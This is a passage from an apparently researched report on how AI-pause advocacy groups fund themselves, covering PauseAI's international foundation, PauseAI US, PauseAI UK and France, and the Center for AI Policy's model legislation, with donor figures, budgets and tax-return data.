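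Another reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because PauseAI does not operate in the United States or China, where companies develop frontier AI. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. A PauseAI supporter replied that countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China could propose terms that neither would see as a surrender.

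The separation from PauseAI US makes this objection harder to answer, because donors who want to fund work in Washington can give to PauseAI US instead. The separation also doesn't fully protect the Dutch foundation's reputation. One commenter refused to donate to the foundation as long as it shared a name with PauseAI US, whose director had criticised the commenter and others in AI safety, unfairly in the commenter's view.

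### Why the two totals differ

According to the appeal, PauseAI had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. But the €715,000 on the donor list was worth about $830,000 in December 2025, six months before the appeal.

Part of the difference must be money that PauseAI had received but not yet spent, since it still had four months of runway, but this probably does not explain all of it. If PauseAI had received $830,000 and spent less than $600,000, it should have had at least $230,000 left. Using that up in four months would mean spending more than $57,000 a month, over twice the rate of its survival budget. Any gifts that arrived in early 2026 would make the gap larger.

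The $600,000 figure may leave out money that the centre passed on to chapters, such as the British one. Or someone may have written dollars instead of euros. If PauseAI had spent €600,000, it would have had €115,000 left, or about $133,000. That would last just over five months on the survival budget, which is close to the runway in the appeal. However, there is no direct evidence of such a mistake.

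PauseAI's other published figures do not help. In June 2026 PauseAI still listed a bank balance of about €90,000 on its roadmap page, the same as in November 2024, and still described almost everyone working on PauseAI as a volunteer. The foundation's first annual report, due by the end of June 2026, would be a better source.

### After October

Soon after the appeal appeared, Fournes commented that PauseAI had just heard of a significant donation, which should extend its runway by two months, from October to about December 2026. Two months on the survival budget cost around $50,000.

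Fournes also said that if the money ran out, PauseAI would return to a structure run by volunteers. It would lose its paid central team, but the chapters could carry on. An organiser in Australia wrote that the chapter there did not rely on central funding and would keep working even if the international organisation stopped for a time.

Public interest rose suddenly in September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the British chapter's campaign within days, after news about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. The French chapter called a march for 14 November from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). A PauseAI rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing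 Street Over AI*). That is more than three times the turnout PauseAI reported for the London march in February.

PauseAI was therefore still active after the date when it had expected to run out of money. But protests cost little and chapters can organise them without central help, so the turnout is weak evidence of how much money the foundation had. It is not known whether the appeal raised enough to keep the paid team beyond December.

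The new supporters could become a source of income. About 4,300 people giving €5 a month would cover the survival budget of $300,000 a year, and far more than that signed up in September. However, they signed up with the British chapter, which now has to raise its own money.

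## PauseAI US: repeated appeals to individuals

In 2023, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had gone on to study wild animal welfare, started organising support for an AI pause, funded by gifts and a personal grant. She then founded PauseAI US and hired two people. In November 2024, the organisation had only enough money to last until the end of the year. An appeal to individuals kept it open, but one man gave nine tenths of the money. Its largest known grant came from FLI and became public in 2026.

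### A lone organiser in 2023

Elmore had spent years organising for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and her first donors came from the same circles. She later wrote on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that gifts of about $400 to $10,000 allowed her to leave her job. The donors were connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. As a private individual, Elmore could not offer a tax deduction, so she had to rely on people who did not need one.

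Elmore also appealed to the wider public. Her GoFundMe fundraiser, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, raised $7,356 of its $10,000 target from 33 donors, an average of $223. The money was for her living costs, events and travel. She told donors that she would discover the right methods as she went along, and suggested starting with letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators.

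In 2023, Lightspeed Grants recommended $88,900 for Elmore, twelve times what the fundraiser brought in. This grant was her main income as a lone organiser, unless she had many gifts near the top of the $400 to $10,000 range. Like the gifts, it went to her personally. She later wrote that she had needed this money "to even get in the big grant game", in which organisations with longer records and more time for fundraising do better.

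### Why there is a separate American group

Elmore registered PauseAI US in California in January 2024, about three weeks before Meindertsma's group became a Dutch foundation. PauseAI US gave lobbying as the main reason for keeping the two legally separate. An American charity has to follow American rules on how much it spends on lobbying, which is simpler if it has its own accounts. Elmore thought of the international body as an incubator for national organisations, which would run most of the campaigns.

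Getting the legal status took much longer than registering the company. Elmore wrote that the process could take more than a year and a half. In the meantime, Manifund acted as fiscal sponsor in return for 5% of all donations to PauseAI US, including those made outside Manifund's website.

Elmore also applied for 501(c)(4) status for a sister organisation, the PauseAI US Action Fund. She didn't expect to need it for some time, because the charity's own lobbying allowance was still large enough.

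Having two organisations made it harder for donors to decide where to give. Michael Dickens, who wanted both to have more money, asked in the comments on the PauseAI US fundraiser how to choose between them. He would have preferred one organisation that could spend a gift wherever it was most useful. Elmore acknowledged her bias and recommended her own group, arguing that the leading AI companies were mostly in the United States and that American policy would largely determine what happened to AI everywhere.

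Elmore also thought PauseAI US was better run. The international body then had no full-time employees, Meindertsma was running it while also running a company, and volunteers held leading positions, which she considered poor planning. The Dutch group wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, while Elmore wanted to hire employees to coordinate them. The average salary in the American group's 2025 budget was about $87,000, enough for nearly forty of the Dutch stipends.

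The two groups' leadership still overlapped in 2024, when Meindertsma was secretary of PauseAI US's five-member board, according to its tax return for that year. By June 2026 the groups were less closely connected, and da Rui and Fournes told donors that PauseAI US had a different leadership team and approach.

### The crisis of November 2024

PauseAI US had done little dedicated fundraising before late 2024. It had received several speculation grants, which are SFF's advances on a main grant. The group was also growing, with its organising director, Felix De Simone, lobbying in Washington since August and Lee Green, a former strategy consultant, newly hired to run operations. SFF's main round then recommended no grant for PauseAI US.

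In its appeal that month, PauseAI US (2024) told EA Forum readers that the result had surprised Elmore. The group said it could pay its full costs only until the end of December, which left about six weeks to raise more money.

The speculation grants were a weak signal, since nearly every applicant in the main round has one. The main round's result was more informative, because one enthusiastic recommender would have been enough to get the group some money. But Elmore could not tell whether the recommenders had considered and rejected the plan or only skimmed it.

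Elmore expected feedback because her application had passed the speculation stage, but none had arrived when readers asked about it. One of them, unsure how much weight to give SFF's decision, wrote that a refusal by an experienced funder is some evidence against a project, but that donors may miss good opportunities if they all follow the same few grantmakers.

Other commenters pointed to Tallinn's investments in AI companies. Elmore believed that Tallinn left the choices to recommenders because of this conflict of interest, and suspected that the recommenders favoured the industry more than they realised. Another commenter replied that Tallinn used recommenders mostly for other reasons. Nobody in the discussion had direct evidence of why SFF had turned the group down.

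The appeal included a simple budget.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Operating costs, such as bookkeeping, software, insurance and payroll tax | about $24,000 |
| Events | $7,500 to $15,000 |
| Total | $291,500 to $299,000 |

Elmore asked for $150,000, enough for the first half of 2025. Salaries made up almost nine tenths of the budget, so the group could save little without losing staff. With the money, the group would hold a protest every quarter, hand out flyers and host a social event every month, and run at least two events to train members of the public in lobbying. Green was to build a website that could manage volunteers and events, and to free Elmore from administration so she could spend more time on strategy and fundraising.

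A reader asked what would happen if the appeal failed, and guessed that losing staff for lack of money does more harm than adding staff does good, which would be a reason to grow slowly and keep a longer runway. Elmore replied that PauseAI US could shrink to just her, earning enough to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. She would keep a few activities and the pending applications for tax status going while she looked for money. If the appeal failed, the organisation would therefore probably lose two of its three jobs but survive.

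Donors questioned the lobbying more than the protests. One was confident that PauseAI US could organise protests, and said no other American group was doing so in the same way. But the donor asked why it should also lobby when the Center for AI Policy and others already did. De Simone answered that those groups concentrated on domestic regulation, while PauseAI US argued for a treaty. He had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August, many of which had never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI, and he planned to visit more than 50 others within six months. Elmore added that a group with a more radical demand could make moderate lobbyists' requests look safer.

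These answers explain the lobbying's purpose, but donors can't tell from a count of meetings whether it worked. De Simone's record was in environmental campaigns, where he had met with about 60 state legislative offices and helped to pass bills in Massachusetts and California.

### One bitcoin

The appeal raised exactly $100,000 through Manifund. The PauseAI US account there lists twelve gifts:

| Size of gift | Number | Total | Share of money |
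|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to $100 | 4 | $350 | 0.4% |
| $400 to $1,000 | 5 | $3,150 | 3.2% |
| $1,500 | 1 | $1,500 | 1.5% |
| $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 | 5.0% |
| $90,000 | 1 | $90,000 | 90.0% |

The $90,000 came from Greg Colbourn, who wrote that he intended to give a similar amount to the international body. The eight gifts listed before his came to $3,750, less than five days of the group's planned spending. Together, the eleven gifts other than his would have covered less than two weeks. They may have come from fewer than eleven people, because at least one donor increased an earlier contribution.

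Most of the people who gave to this appeal were therefore small donors, but most of the money came from larger gifts. The median gift was $450 and the average was $8,333. If Colbourn had not given, Elmore would probably have had to run the minimal version of the group or find another rich supporter before the end of the year.

Colbourn gave one bitcoin, worth about $90,000 at the time. Giving it through Manifund let him avoid British capital gains tax and donate about 32% more. His figure fits the top rate of 24%, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier. If he had paid almost nothing for the coin, selling it would have left about $68,400 after tax, and $90,000 is 32% more than that. American donors can also avoid capital gains tax by giving an asset instead of selling it, so charity status is valuable to a campaign whose supporters include early investors in cryptocurrency.

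Colbourn donated because he thought humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if campaigns like this one won a global moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. "There's no point being rich when the world ends", he wrote. He was disappointed that the large AI safety funders still concentrated on technical safety work, where he saw too little progress even in theory. He was also impressed by Elmore and Meindertsma. He urged other people worth at least a million to give similar amounts.

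To accept this argument in full, a donor has to believe that the danger is near, that technical work will not remove it in time, and that protests and lobbying have a real chance of bringing about a moratorium. Elmore was less pessimistic than Colbourn and thought the work would be worth funding even if extinction were less likely or further away. Her own case depended on how much a grassroots movement could influence crucial decisions.

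That influence is hard to measure. One reader offered to bet on whether PauseAI US would have any notable success within five years, or could otherwise show that it had cut the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by, for example, half a basis point (0.005 percentage points). An outside judge would decide the bet. Elmore declined because she thought working out the terms would waste time and few testable predictions would settle whether the group deserved money.

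At least one other donor gave on a judgement that was hard to test. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), an essay on the EA Forum, describes gifts to both PauseAI US and the international body in the previous year. The donor had only guessed that protests were effective, but had since become more confident that peaceful ones probably help.

### The donation election

Elmore also asked for votes in the EA Forum's annual donation election, in which users decided which charities should share a pot of donated money. PauseAI US was a candidate in 2024, and Elmore saw the Animal Welfare Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, as its main rival.

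Elmore argued that the same sum would matter more to PauseAI US than to the Animal Welfare Fund, which would not shrink to one person if it lost the vote and could raise money from sources that exclude political groups. She also told voters that PauseAI US had no big funders and that Open Philanthropy would not fund it, for political reasons.

A donor called Jason increased his contribution to PauseAI US because of its position in the election. He commented on the group's fundraiser that, during the voting, it was ahead of all the other candidates that worked on catastrophic risks, though not high enough to receive a share of the pot. He saw the votes as a sign of broad support, which complemented the large sums from a few people.

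Elmore had thought PauseAI US had a good chance of winning the election. When the group closed its fundraiser, it thanked donors for the $100,000 and mentioned no money from the election. The election's clearest financial effect was Jason's larger gift. No gift on Manifund apart from Colbourn's exceeded $5,000.

### The accounts for 2024

PauseAI US's first tax return covers 2024. Siviq, a database of American nonprofits, gives these figures from it:

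| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $288,319 |
| Spending | $249,095 |
| Surplus | $39,224 |
| Cash at the end of the year | $113,534 |
| Debts at the end of the year | $79,240 |

PauseAI US had nearly run out of money, and its surplus probably comes entirely from the November appeal. Grantable, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists a $100,000 payment in 2024 from Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, with the stated purpose of funding PauseAI US's work in 2025. If PauseAI US counted the whole payment as 2024 income, then without it the group would have had a deficit of about $61,000 and less than $14,000 in cash.

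On the same assumption, Colbourn provided 31% of the group's income for the year, much less than his 90% share of the appeal. PauseAI US received about $188,000 from other sources over the whole year, including SFF's speculation grants, but it had almost no other support when it was running out of money.

The group owed $64,676 of the debts to its own officers, directors or key employees, probably mostly to Elmore for unpaid salary. She explained in the appeal that she had worked without pay before the organisation was ready to employ her, and had later gone without more of her salary when it could not afford to pay. The group recorded these sums as back pay. She intended to donate some of it and reserved the right to claim the rest one day.

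Elmore had also taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of her income, and a reader asked whether gifts to PauseAI US would end up with other charities. She replied that she was already well ahead on the pledge because she had given so much of her salary to the group. Even these donations cost the group money, since it had to run her back pay through payroll and pay tax on it before she could donate it back.

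If the whole $64,676 was owed to Elmore, she was the group's second-largest known source of finance in 2024, after Colbourn. At the rate of spending planned for 2025, the group's cash would have lasted between four and five months, but paying all its debts would have left about $34,000, enough for six weeks. Siviq ranks its debts, relative to its assets, above those of 91% of similar nonprofits. A founder who doesn't demand her back pay gives a small group more time, but another organisation could not count on this support.

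The return also shows that PauseAI US had three employees in 2024 and spent $206,554 on pay, payroll taxes and benefits, or 83% of its total spending. It paid no rent. Accounting cost $19,138, and bank and transaction fees, probably including Manifund's 5% fee, came to $11,633. Travel and advertising together cost less than $3,000.

PauseAI US spent the most on public education ($68,453), followed by management ($64,038), volunteers and the online community ($55,625), and fundraising ($39,227). It spent only $21,752 on lobbying, including De Simone's work in Washington and workshops for volunteers. A charity of this size could have spent at least $40,000 on lobbying under the spending test. PauseAI US used about half of that, so lack of money limited its lobbying more than its tax status did.

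### After the appeal

Soon after the appeal, PauseAI US received its own 501(c)(3) status and ended its arrangement with Manifund, so it no longer had to pay the 5% fee, which would have cost about $14,000 a year at 2024 donation levels. It moved its fundraising to platforms with lower fees. PauseAI US has since cut ties with Manifund altogether to protest Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

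In its closing message to donors, the group said the $100,000 was more than a third of its runway for 2025. The original target was enough for half the year. Elmore, the group's executive director and only fundraiser, therefore had to start raising money again almost immediately.

Less is known about how PauseAI US funded itself for the rest of 2025. SFF recommended nothing for it that year either. The group's 2025 tax return was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension, and American returns often take months to appear in public databases.

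On 12 May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, with Elmore listed as the person responsible. The grant was twice the size of the whole 2024 appeal and four fifths of the group's spending that year. It was for public awareness and community building around the message that nobody should build powerful AI systems before knowing how to keep them safe. The stated purpose does not include lobbying, so the group may still need other money to persuade Congress.

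FLI's grant also meant that PauseAI US now depended on an institution instead of an individual. In 2024 the group's survival had depended on one rich person who read an appeal and could decide within days. FLI has staff and a budget, and it had given the Dutch foundation more than twice as much the year before. But that earlier grant was followed by a warning that the money would run out, and a single grant to PauseAI US offers no more security. FLI's $200,000 would cover 68% of the group's annual budget of about $295,000.

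### Local groups and a fundraiser for software

In 2024 PauseAI US named protests and lobbying as its two main activities. By October 2026 its donation page listed media work, local groups led by volunteers, and grassroots lobbying. PauseAI US reported that it had founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. It trains their leaders to run events, collect petitions and arrange meetings with their own representatives.

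Volunteers make this kind of growth affordable, but coordinating them still costs money. One of the group's fundraisers asked for $10,000 for a two-year license, the shortest available, for Muster, a program that helps supporters contact legislators. At the time, staff had to guide callers through several steps and record the calls in an online form, and PauseAI US believed that many people didn't finish the steps or made calls that nobody recorded. It had counted more than a thousand calls, including about 500 opposing attempts by Congress to override state AI laws.

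The fundraiser had reached $6,375 from nine supporters by October 2026. Set beside the earlier online appeals, it gives some idea of what the group can raise from the public in this way:

| Appeal | Target | Raised | Gifts or donors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmore's GoFundMe page | $10,000 | $7,356 | 33 | $223 |
| Manifund, 2024 | $150,000 | $100,000 | 12 | $8,333 |
| Manifund, without Colbourn | – | $10,000 | 11 | $909 |
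| Advocacy software | $10,000 | $6,375 | 9 | $708 |

None of the three campaigns reached its target. Excluding Colbourn's bitcoin, they raised $23,731 from 53 gifts or donors, slightly less than one month of the group's 2025 budget. The table leaves out gifts made directly to Elmore or the organisation, including the early ones of up to $10,000, so it understates what individuals have contributed. It still suggests that short public campaigns can pay for a piece of software or an event, but that salaries depend on large gifts and grants.

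PauseAI US did not pursue regular small donations in 2024, though they might have been steadier. When a reader asked whether monthly gifts would be more useful than a single payment, Elmore preferred the latter. The group was too small to count on uncertain future income, and it would have had to set up its payment system again after leaving Manifund. That made sense for an organisation with six weeks of money left, but it also meant the appeal did little to prevent the next shortage.

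Gates writes that groups that are always short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and hold back from ambitious work they might otherwise do well. PauseAI US's 2024 plans only partly fit this description. The group kept hiring and expanding its lobbying until its money nearly ran out, and was cautious mainly in its minimal plan for what would follow.

In late 2026 PauseAI US still described its staff as small, but its donation page gave no headcount or runway. At the group's actual 2024 spending or planned 2025 spending, FLI's $200,000 grant would last roughly eight to ten months. If the money arrived when FLI published the grant, it alone would have paid for the group until early 2027. This estimate assumes no payroll growth and no other income.

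## PauseAI UK and PauseAI France: grants from the centre and members' dues

PauseAI's British chapter relied on funding from the Dutch foundation. That funding was due to end in June 2026, after which the chapter would have to raise about £100,000 a year itself. The French chapter has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, although dues alone probably do not cover their wages.

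### What the foundation paid for in Britain

Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who is also studying for a doctorate at Oxford, runs PauseAI UK. He joined PauseAI's first protest in May 2023 and volunteered for two and a half years before he received a salary. He was running the chapter largely alone when he began spending most of his time on it in mid-2025. Matilda da Rui, who co-wrote PauseAI's funding appeal of June 2026, has since become his deputy.

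The British chapter had been a separate company since 2023 but operated as a division of the Dutch foundation and did not ask for its own donations. At the current rate, running the chapter for a year costs more than a quarter of what FLI gave the foundation in 2025.

Some of the foundation's spending on the chapter bought services for the whole movement, because the British team ran both PauseCon training conferences on the foundation's behalf. According to *one year of pauseai uk*, Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer who had attended the first conference, in London, initiated and funded the second, in Brussels.

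The chapter aimed most of its other work at Parliament. In August 2025 it published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 63 British politicians signed. The letter accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter, but there is no direct evidence that the letter led to this.

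In December 2025 the chapter helped arrange a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss a subject without voting on legislation. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted parts of some speeches. Miller told a reader he believed three MPs had used this material: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Mohamed later tabled one of the chapter's amendments to a cybersecurity bill and asked for its advice on questions to ministers. All three sit in opposition, so the amendment would need government support to pass.

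The same reader asked about a film screening the chapter had held in Parliament to inform members about AI legislation. Miller replied that two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended. After its first year, the chapter therefore had one useful ally in Parliament, a few friendly contacts and a long list of signatures. That is a fair return on £100,000 for a new lobbying group, but much less than a reader would expect from the list of events.

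Its protests are harder to judge. The chapter told donors that attendance had been doubling about every seven months. The reader objected that turnout had been flat from November 2023 to May 2024 and had dipped in February 2025. The reader also said that only about 150 of the 300 marchers in February 2026 had come with PauseAI. Miller accepted most of this, though he thought 150 was a little low, and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure.

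Miller said turnout dipped because he had been busy and had put far less work into that protest. He added that turnout always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. If he is right, this is a better argument for paying staff than the growth curve, because it links attendance directly to organisers' hours.

### Replacing the grant

The British review appeared on 5 June 2026, less than four weeks before the foundation's support was due to end, and reported that the chapter had no money to keep operating after that. The foundation was short of money too. Supporting the British chapter for another year would have cost roughly $130,000, more than two fifths of the $300,000 the foundation needed for its own survival budget.

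The British chapter had no reason to build a donor base until it moved to independent fundraising, and then it had very little time to do so. The chapter and the foundation also appealed to readers of the same two online forums in the same month, so they may have competed for the same donations.

By 11 June PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 from individuals. In an appeal on Manifund about a month later, it reported receiving about £13,000 over the previous two months from individual donors and members of its community, whom it did not name. The money was for salaries and other core costs.

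At £100,000 a year, £13,000 lasts less than seven weeks, so the three months of runway the chapter reported must have depended on either other money or cutting its spending by about half. If gifts had kept arriving at the same rate, they would have totalled £78,000 in a year, not far short of the full budget. However, a first appeal usually reaches the most willing supporters, and many of them give only once.

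In August 2026 PauseAI UK still had a balance of $0 on Manifund, and its appeal there was waiting for an administrator's approval. It is not known how much the chapter raised elsewhere after early July, or whether it has secured a full year's budget. It was still running campaigns in September, when tens of thousands of people signed up to one of them.

The chapter's legal form makes the target harder to reach. Miller says that PauseAI UK is not a registered charity because of its political activity, so it cannot claim Gift Aid. A charity could reach £100,000 with £80,000 in donations from British taxpayers, because the government would add the other £20,000.

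Miller also estimated what more money would achieve. He put the chance of recruiting 10,000 volunteers who each give five hours a month at about 20% with the current staff and funding, and about 50% with a staff of ten. The deadline was the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In mid-2026 the chapter had about 20 people who regularly helped behind the scenes and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events, so reaching 10,000 would mean growing about a hundredfold. Miller did not explain how he reached either percentage.

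### Anonymous donors

Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but he has written that a large fraction of the funding available to the chapter comes from donors who insist that they not be named publicly. He says the chapter urgently needs to hire, so it has adopted rules for accepting such gifts.

The rules distinguish donors who are anonymous only to the public from donors whom even PauseAI UK cannot identify, and the chapter accepts larger gifts only from donors it can identify. If only the chapter knows who a donor is, the campaign could secretly serve that donor's interests. For example, an investor in one AI company might want protests against its competitor, or an investor betting against the industry might want a pause to push share prices down. A foreign government might want Britain to regulate British companies more strictly.

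Donors also have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous. Some work for AI companies and fear retaliation from their employer. Others support political candidates and worry that industry-funded campaign groups would attack those candidates in response. Some don't want other charities to ask them for money.

Miller rejects donations from people unknown even to the chapter. Such donations might seem safer, since nobody can do favours for a person they cannot identify, but Miller objects that outsiders could not check that the chapter really did not know who the donor was. Even its own board could not be sure that the director did not know. The chapter might also unknowingly take money from someone under sanctions.

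The checks depend on the size of the gift:

| Gift | What PauseAI UK asks or checks |
|---|---|
| Above £1,000 | Name, email address and country of residence; a quick search for sanctions, political office or notoriety |
| Above £10,000 | All of the above, plus nationality, the name on the paying account, where the money came from, whether the donor is acting for a third party or foreign power, whether the donor will remain solvent, and any major financial interests in AI |

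The lower threshold is meant to stop large donors from avoiding the main checks by splitting a gift. A donor could still give £20,000 without any checks, but only by making at least twenty separate payments.

AI investments do not usually disqualify a donor, and donors need not declare diversified holdings such as index funds. The chapter worries more about a stake that could give a donor a reason to steer the chapter's strategy, such as towards targeting Anthropic but not OpenAI. In such a case the board must ensure that the gift comes with no conditions, and the chapter will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy.

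The board approves the gifts. Its members are Miller, Meindertsma, the futurist David Wood and the AI alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock. Only Miller has ever received pay from PauseAI. Similar rules apply to professional donor advisers. An adviser with many rich clients can often get a group funded by recommending it, so a hostile adviser could have as much influence as a hostile donor.

Miller raises several objections to his own policy. Anonymous donors make support for a pause look like something to be ashamed of, when the campaign wants people to see it as common sense. There are also few potential donors, so if the chapter confirmed who had not given, people could work out who had. The chapter therefore has to keep refusals secret too, which makes it harder to get fundraising advice. Miller also addresses whether a pause campaign should take money from employees of AI companies at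 all. He answers that some of their jobs may help with safety and that he would not stop anyone from supporting the cause.

Another weakness of the checks is that they rely heavily on what donors declare about themselves and on a board whose members all want the chapter to survive, and the public has to trust both. Other British organisations disclose more. Under its *Donation refusal policy*, for example, the fact-checking charity Full Fact names every funder that gives more than £25,000 a year. A gift of that size would cover a quarter of PauseAI UK's budget, and the public might never learn who had made it. The chapter could reduce the problem by publishing the size of its largest gifts without the names, which would at least show how much it depended on one person.

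### Can French dues pay a salary?

PauseAI France (Pause IA in French) is an association based in Paris. Da Rui and Fournes call it the federation's first self-sustaining chapter and say it has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. They also report that it started ten local groups in the first half of 2026 and asked candidates in the municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety. They do not give the dues, the number of staff or the chapter's total income in their appeal.

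Even so, the dues required can be estimated. A full-time job at the French minimum wage costs roughly €22,000 a year in gross pay, plus a small amount in employer contributions, most of which the state waives at this wage.

| Dues per member per year | Income from 100 members | Share of one minimum-wage salary |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €2,000 | 9% |
| €50 | €5,000 | 23% |
| €120 | €12,000 | 55% |
| €220 | €22,000 | 100% |

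Many French associations charge members a few tens of euros a year. If a hundred members each paid €50, the €5,000 raised would not cover three months of one minimum-wage job. It would cover a year of stipends for two volunteers at €175 a month, the rate PauseAI offers its organisers elsewhere.

Dues of €220 are high but not absurd, since the average gift in PauseAI's December 2025 appeal was €231. But that appeal drew only 46 donations from the whole international movement, so it is unlikely that more than a hundred people in one country pay a similar sum every year as a condition of membership.

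The chapter therefore almost certainly has other income, unless its staff work only a few hours a week. Gifts are the most likely source. HelloAsso (2025), a French payment platform for associations, reported that in 2024, groups working for social, environmental and similar causes got about 15% of the money they collected through it from memberships and about half from gifts. If Pause IA had the same mix and charged members €50, its total income would be around €33,000, enough for one modest salary and some expenses. This estimate is rough because HelloAsso's figures cover only money that passed through its platform.

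A large grant is less likely, because Miller wrote in June 2026 that only the Dutch foundation and PauseAI US had so far received significant funding. But the foundation had advertised for a paid leader of the French chapter when it announced the FLI grant, so it may have helped pay the first salary before the chapter could cover it alone.

The chapter may therefore be "self-sustaining" in the sense that it covers its costs without regular help from the centre, though this does not mean that members' dues pay for everything. The description also leaves out the unpaid work that built the chapter. Fournes spent most of two full-time years on it, and paying someone the minimum wage for two years would have cost about €44,000. A new chapter without such a volunteer would need start-up money, and the foundation plans to provide meaningful funding for new chapters only if its own budget reaches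 about $1 million a year.

### How each model can fail

Central funding let the British chapter hire staff before it had any donors. The drawback became clear in June 2026, when a funding shortage in the Netherlands left the chapter in London short of money within weeks. If the foundation had been paying staff at more chapters, more of them would have run into trouble at once, even if their own campaigns were going well.

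A membership chapter is less likely than a grant-funded one to lose its income suddenly. If ten of a hundred members leave, it loses a tenth of its dues. It can still lose staff if a few larger donors provide the rest of its income and stop giving. Growth is also slow. Pause IA would have to roughly double its income to hire a second person on the same terms, and the volunteers who recruit members also have to organise its campaigns.

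The British chapter is currently too small to copy the French one. Its 120 or so active volunteers would each have to pay more than £800 a year in dues to cover the budget. The people who signed up in September are a more promising source. About 1,700 of them giving £5 a month would bring in £100,000 a year. If 20,000 people signed up, that is roughly one in twelve, which is a high share for people who have so far only joined an online campaign.

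## The Center for AI Policy: a lobbying group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strict frontier-model legislation from June 2023 until about the end of May 2025. It employed professional lobbyists in Washington, and its final annual budget of $1.6 million was more than five times that of PauseAI US. In 2024 several donors gave it six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Most of the funders it approached in 2025 turned it down, and it closed about five months after reaching its full size.

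### The model bill

When the group started, it said it aimed to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. Its founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, which would require knowing where the computing hardware was and employing people who understood the risks. The group drafted a law to create that capacity and offered it to Congress as model legislation, a ready-made text that members can introduce or borrow from.

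The Center for AI Policy released the first version of its model legislation on 9 April 2024. According to the group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it would have created a federal administration for frontier AI, with permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protections and emergency powers. The draft had no sponsors in Congress, according to a Politico Pro article published that day and quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

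Critics attacked the emergency powers in particular. One claimed they could last for six months. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

The second version, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) released on 29 April 2025, relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, to make it more attractive to Republicans. It would have worked like this:

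1. Developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, or that made only narrow systems, would be exempt.
2. Any other developer would have to hire independent auditors, who would check whether its safeguards against a catastrophe were adequate.
3. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards.
4. The developer could deploy the system only once the office had issued a permit.

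Some developers already invited outside evaluators to test their models, but Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators had little bargaining power. Companies often gave them a preview version instead of the final model, or too little time for testing. If a company could not release its model without a satisfactory audit, the auditors could insist on proper access. The office could also adjust the bill's technical thresholds as AI changed. Green-Lowe pointed this out to a critic who thought otherwise.

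The bill's liability rules would apply even to a company with a permit, because a regulator never knows everything the company knows about its own product. If a model's developer and a business partner together caused a catastrophe, victims could recover the full damages from either of them, so the developer could not avoid paying by blaming a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, but private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

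The hardware rules would have required the largest data centres to meet security standards and verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report those sales. With this information, the government could have seen who was accumulating chips and noticed sudden changes.

The emergency powers were for cases where an AI system was already causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control. Green-Lowe argued that without such a law, officials might lose days working out what they were allowed to do, or overreact by nationalising the whole industry.

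The group also asked for smaller measures. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that Congress was unlikely to pass major legislation in an election year and proposed cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections instead. The group publicly endorsed about a dozen moderate bills. It spent less time on these bills because it thought they would probably pass whenever Congress returned to the subject, and because other organisations were better placed to promote them.

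### Why it did not ask for a pause

The Center for AI Policy never called for a pause. Green-Lowe accepted that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when the group raised a ban or a pause with congressional staff, it got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. When it talked about mandatory audits, staff invited it back to meet more senior colleagues and comment on draft bills.

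PauseAI US has met lawmakers to argue for a treaty, so some are evidently willing to meet people with a more radical demand. The meetings alone do not show how the lawmakers reacted.

The model bill would also have made a later pause easier, because the government would already have done much of the preparation. Without it, a government that decided on a moratorium would first have to find out who owned the chips and who was leasing the data centres. It would then need to hire technical experts, have them agree on which models counted as advanced, and compare those standards with what companies were doing. Green-Lowe estimated that this would take at least several months.

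### From four volunteers to a staff of ten

The group's founders had no political experience, and it took more than a year and a half to build the team it wanted.

| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Four volunteers | First gifts from Lightspeed Grants and private donors |
| Winter 2023 | First few professional hires; most of the volunteers leave soon afterwards | – |
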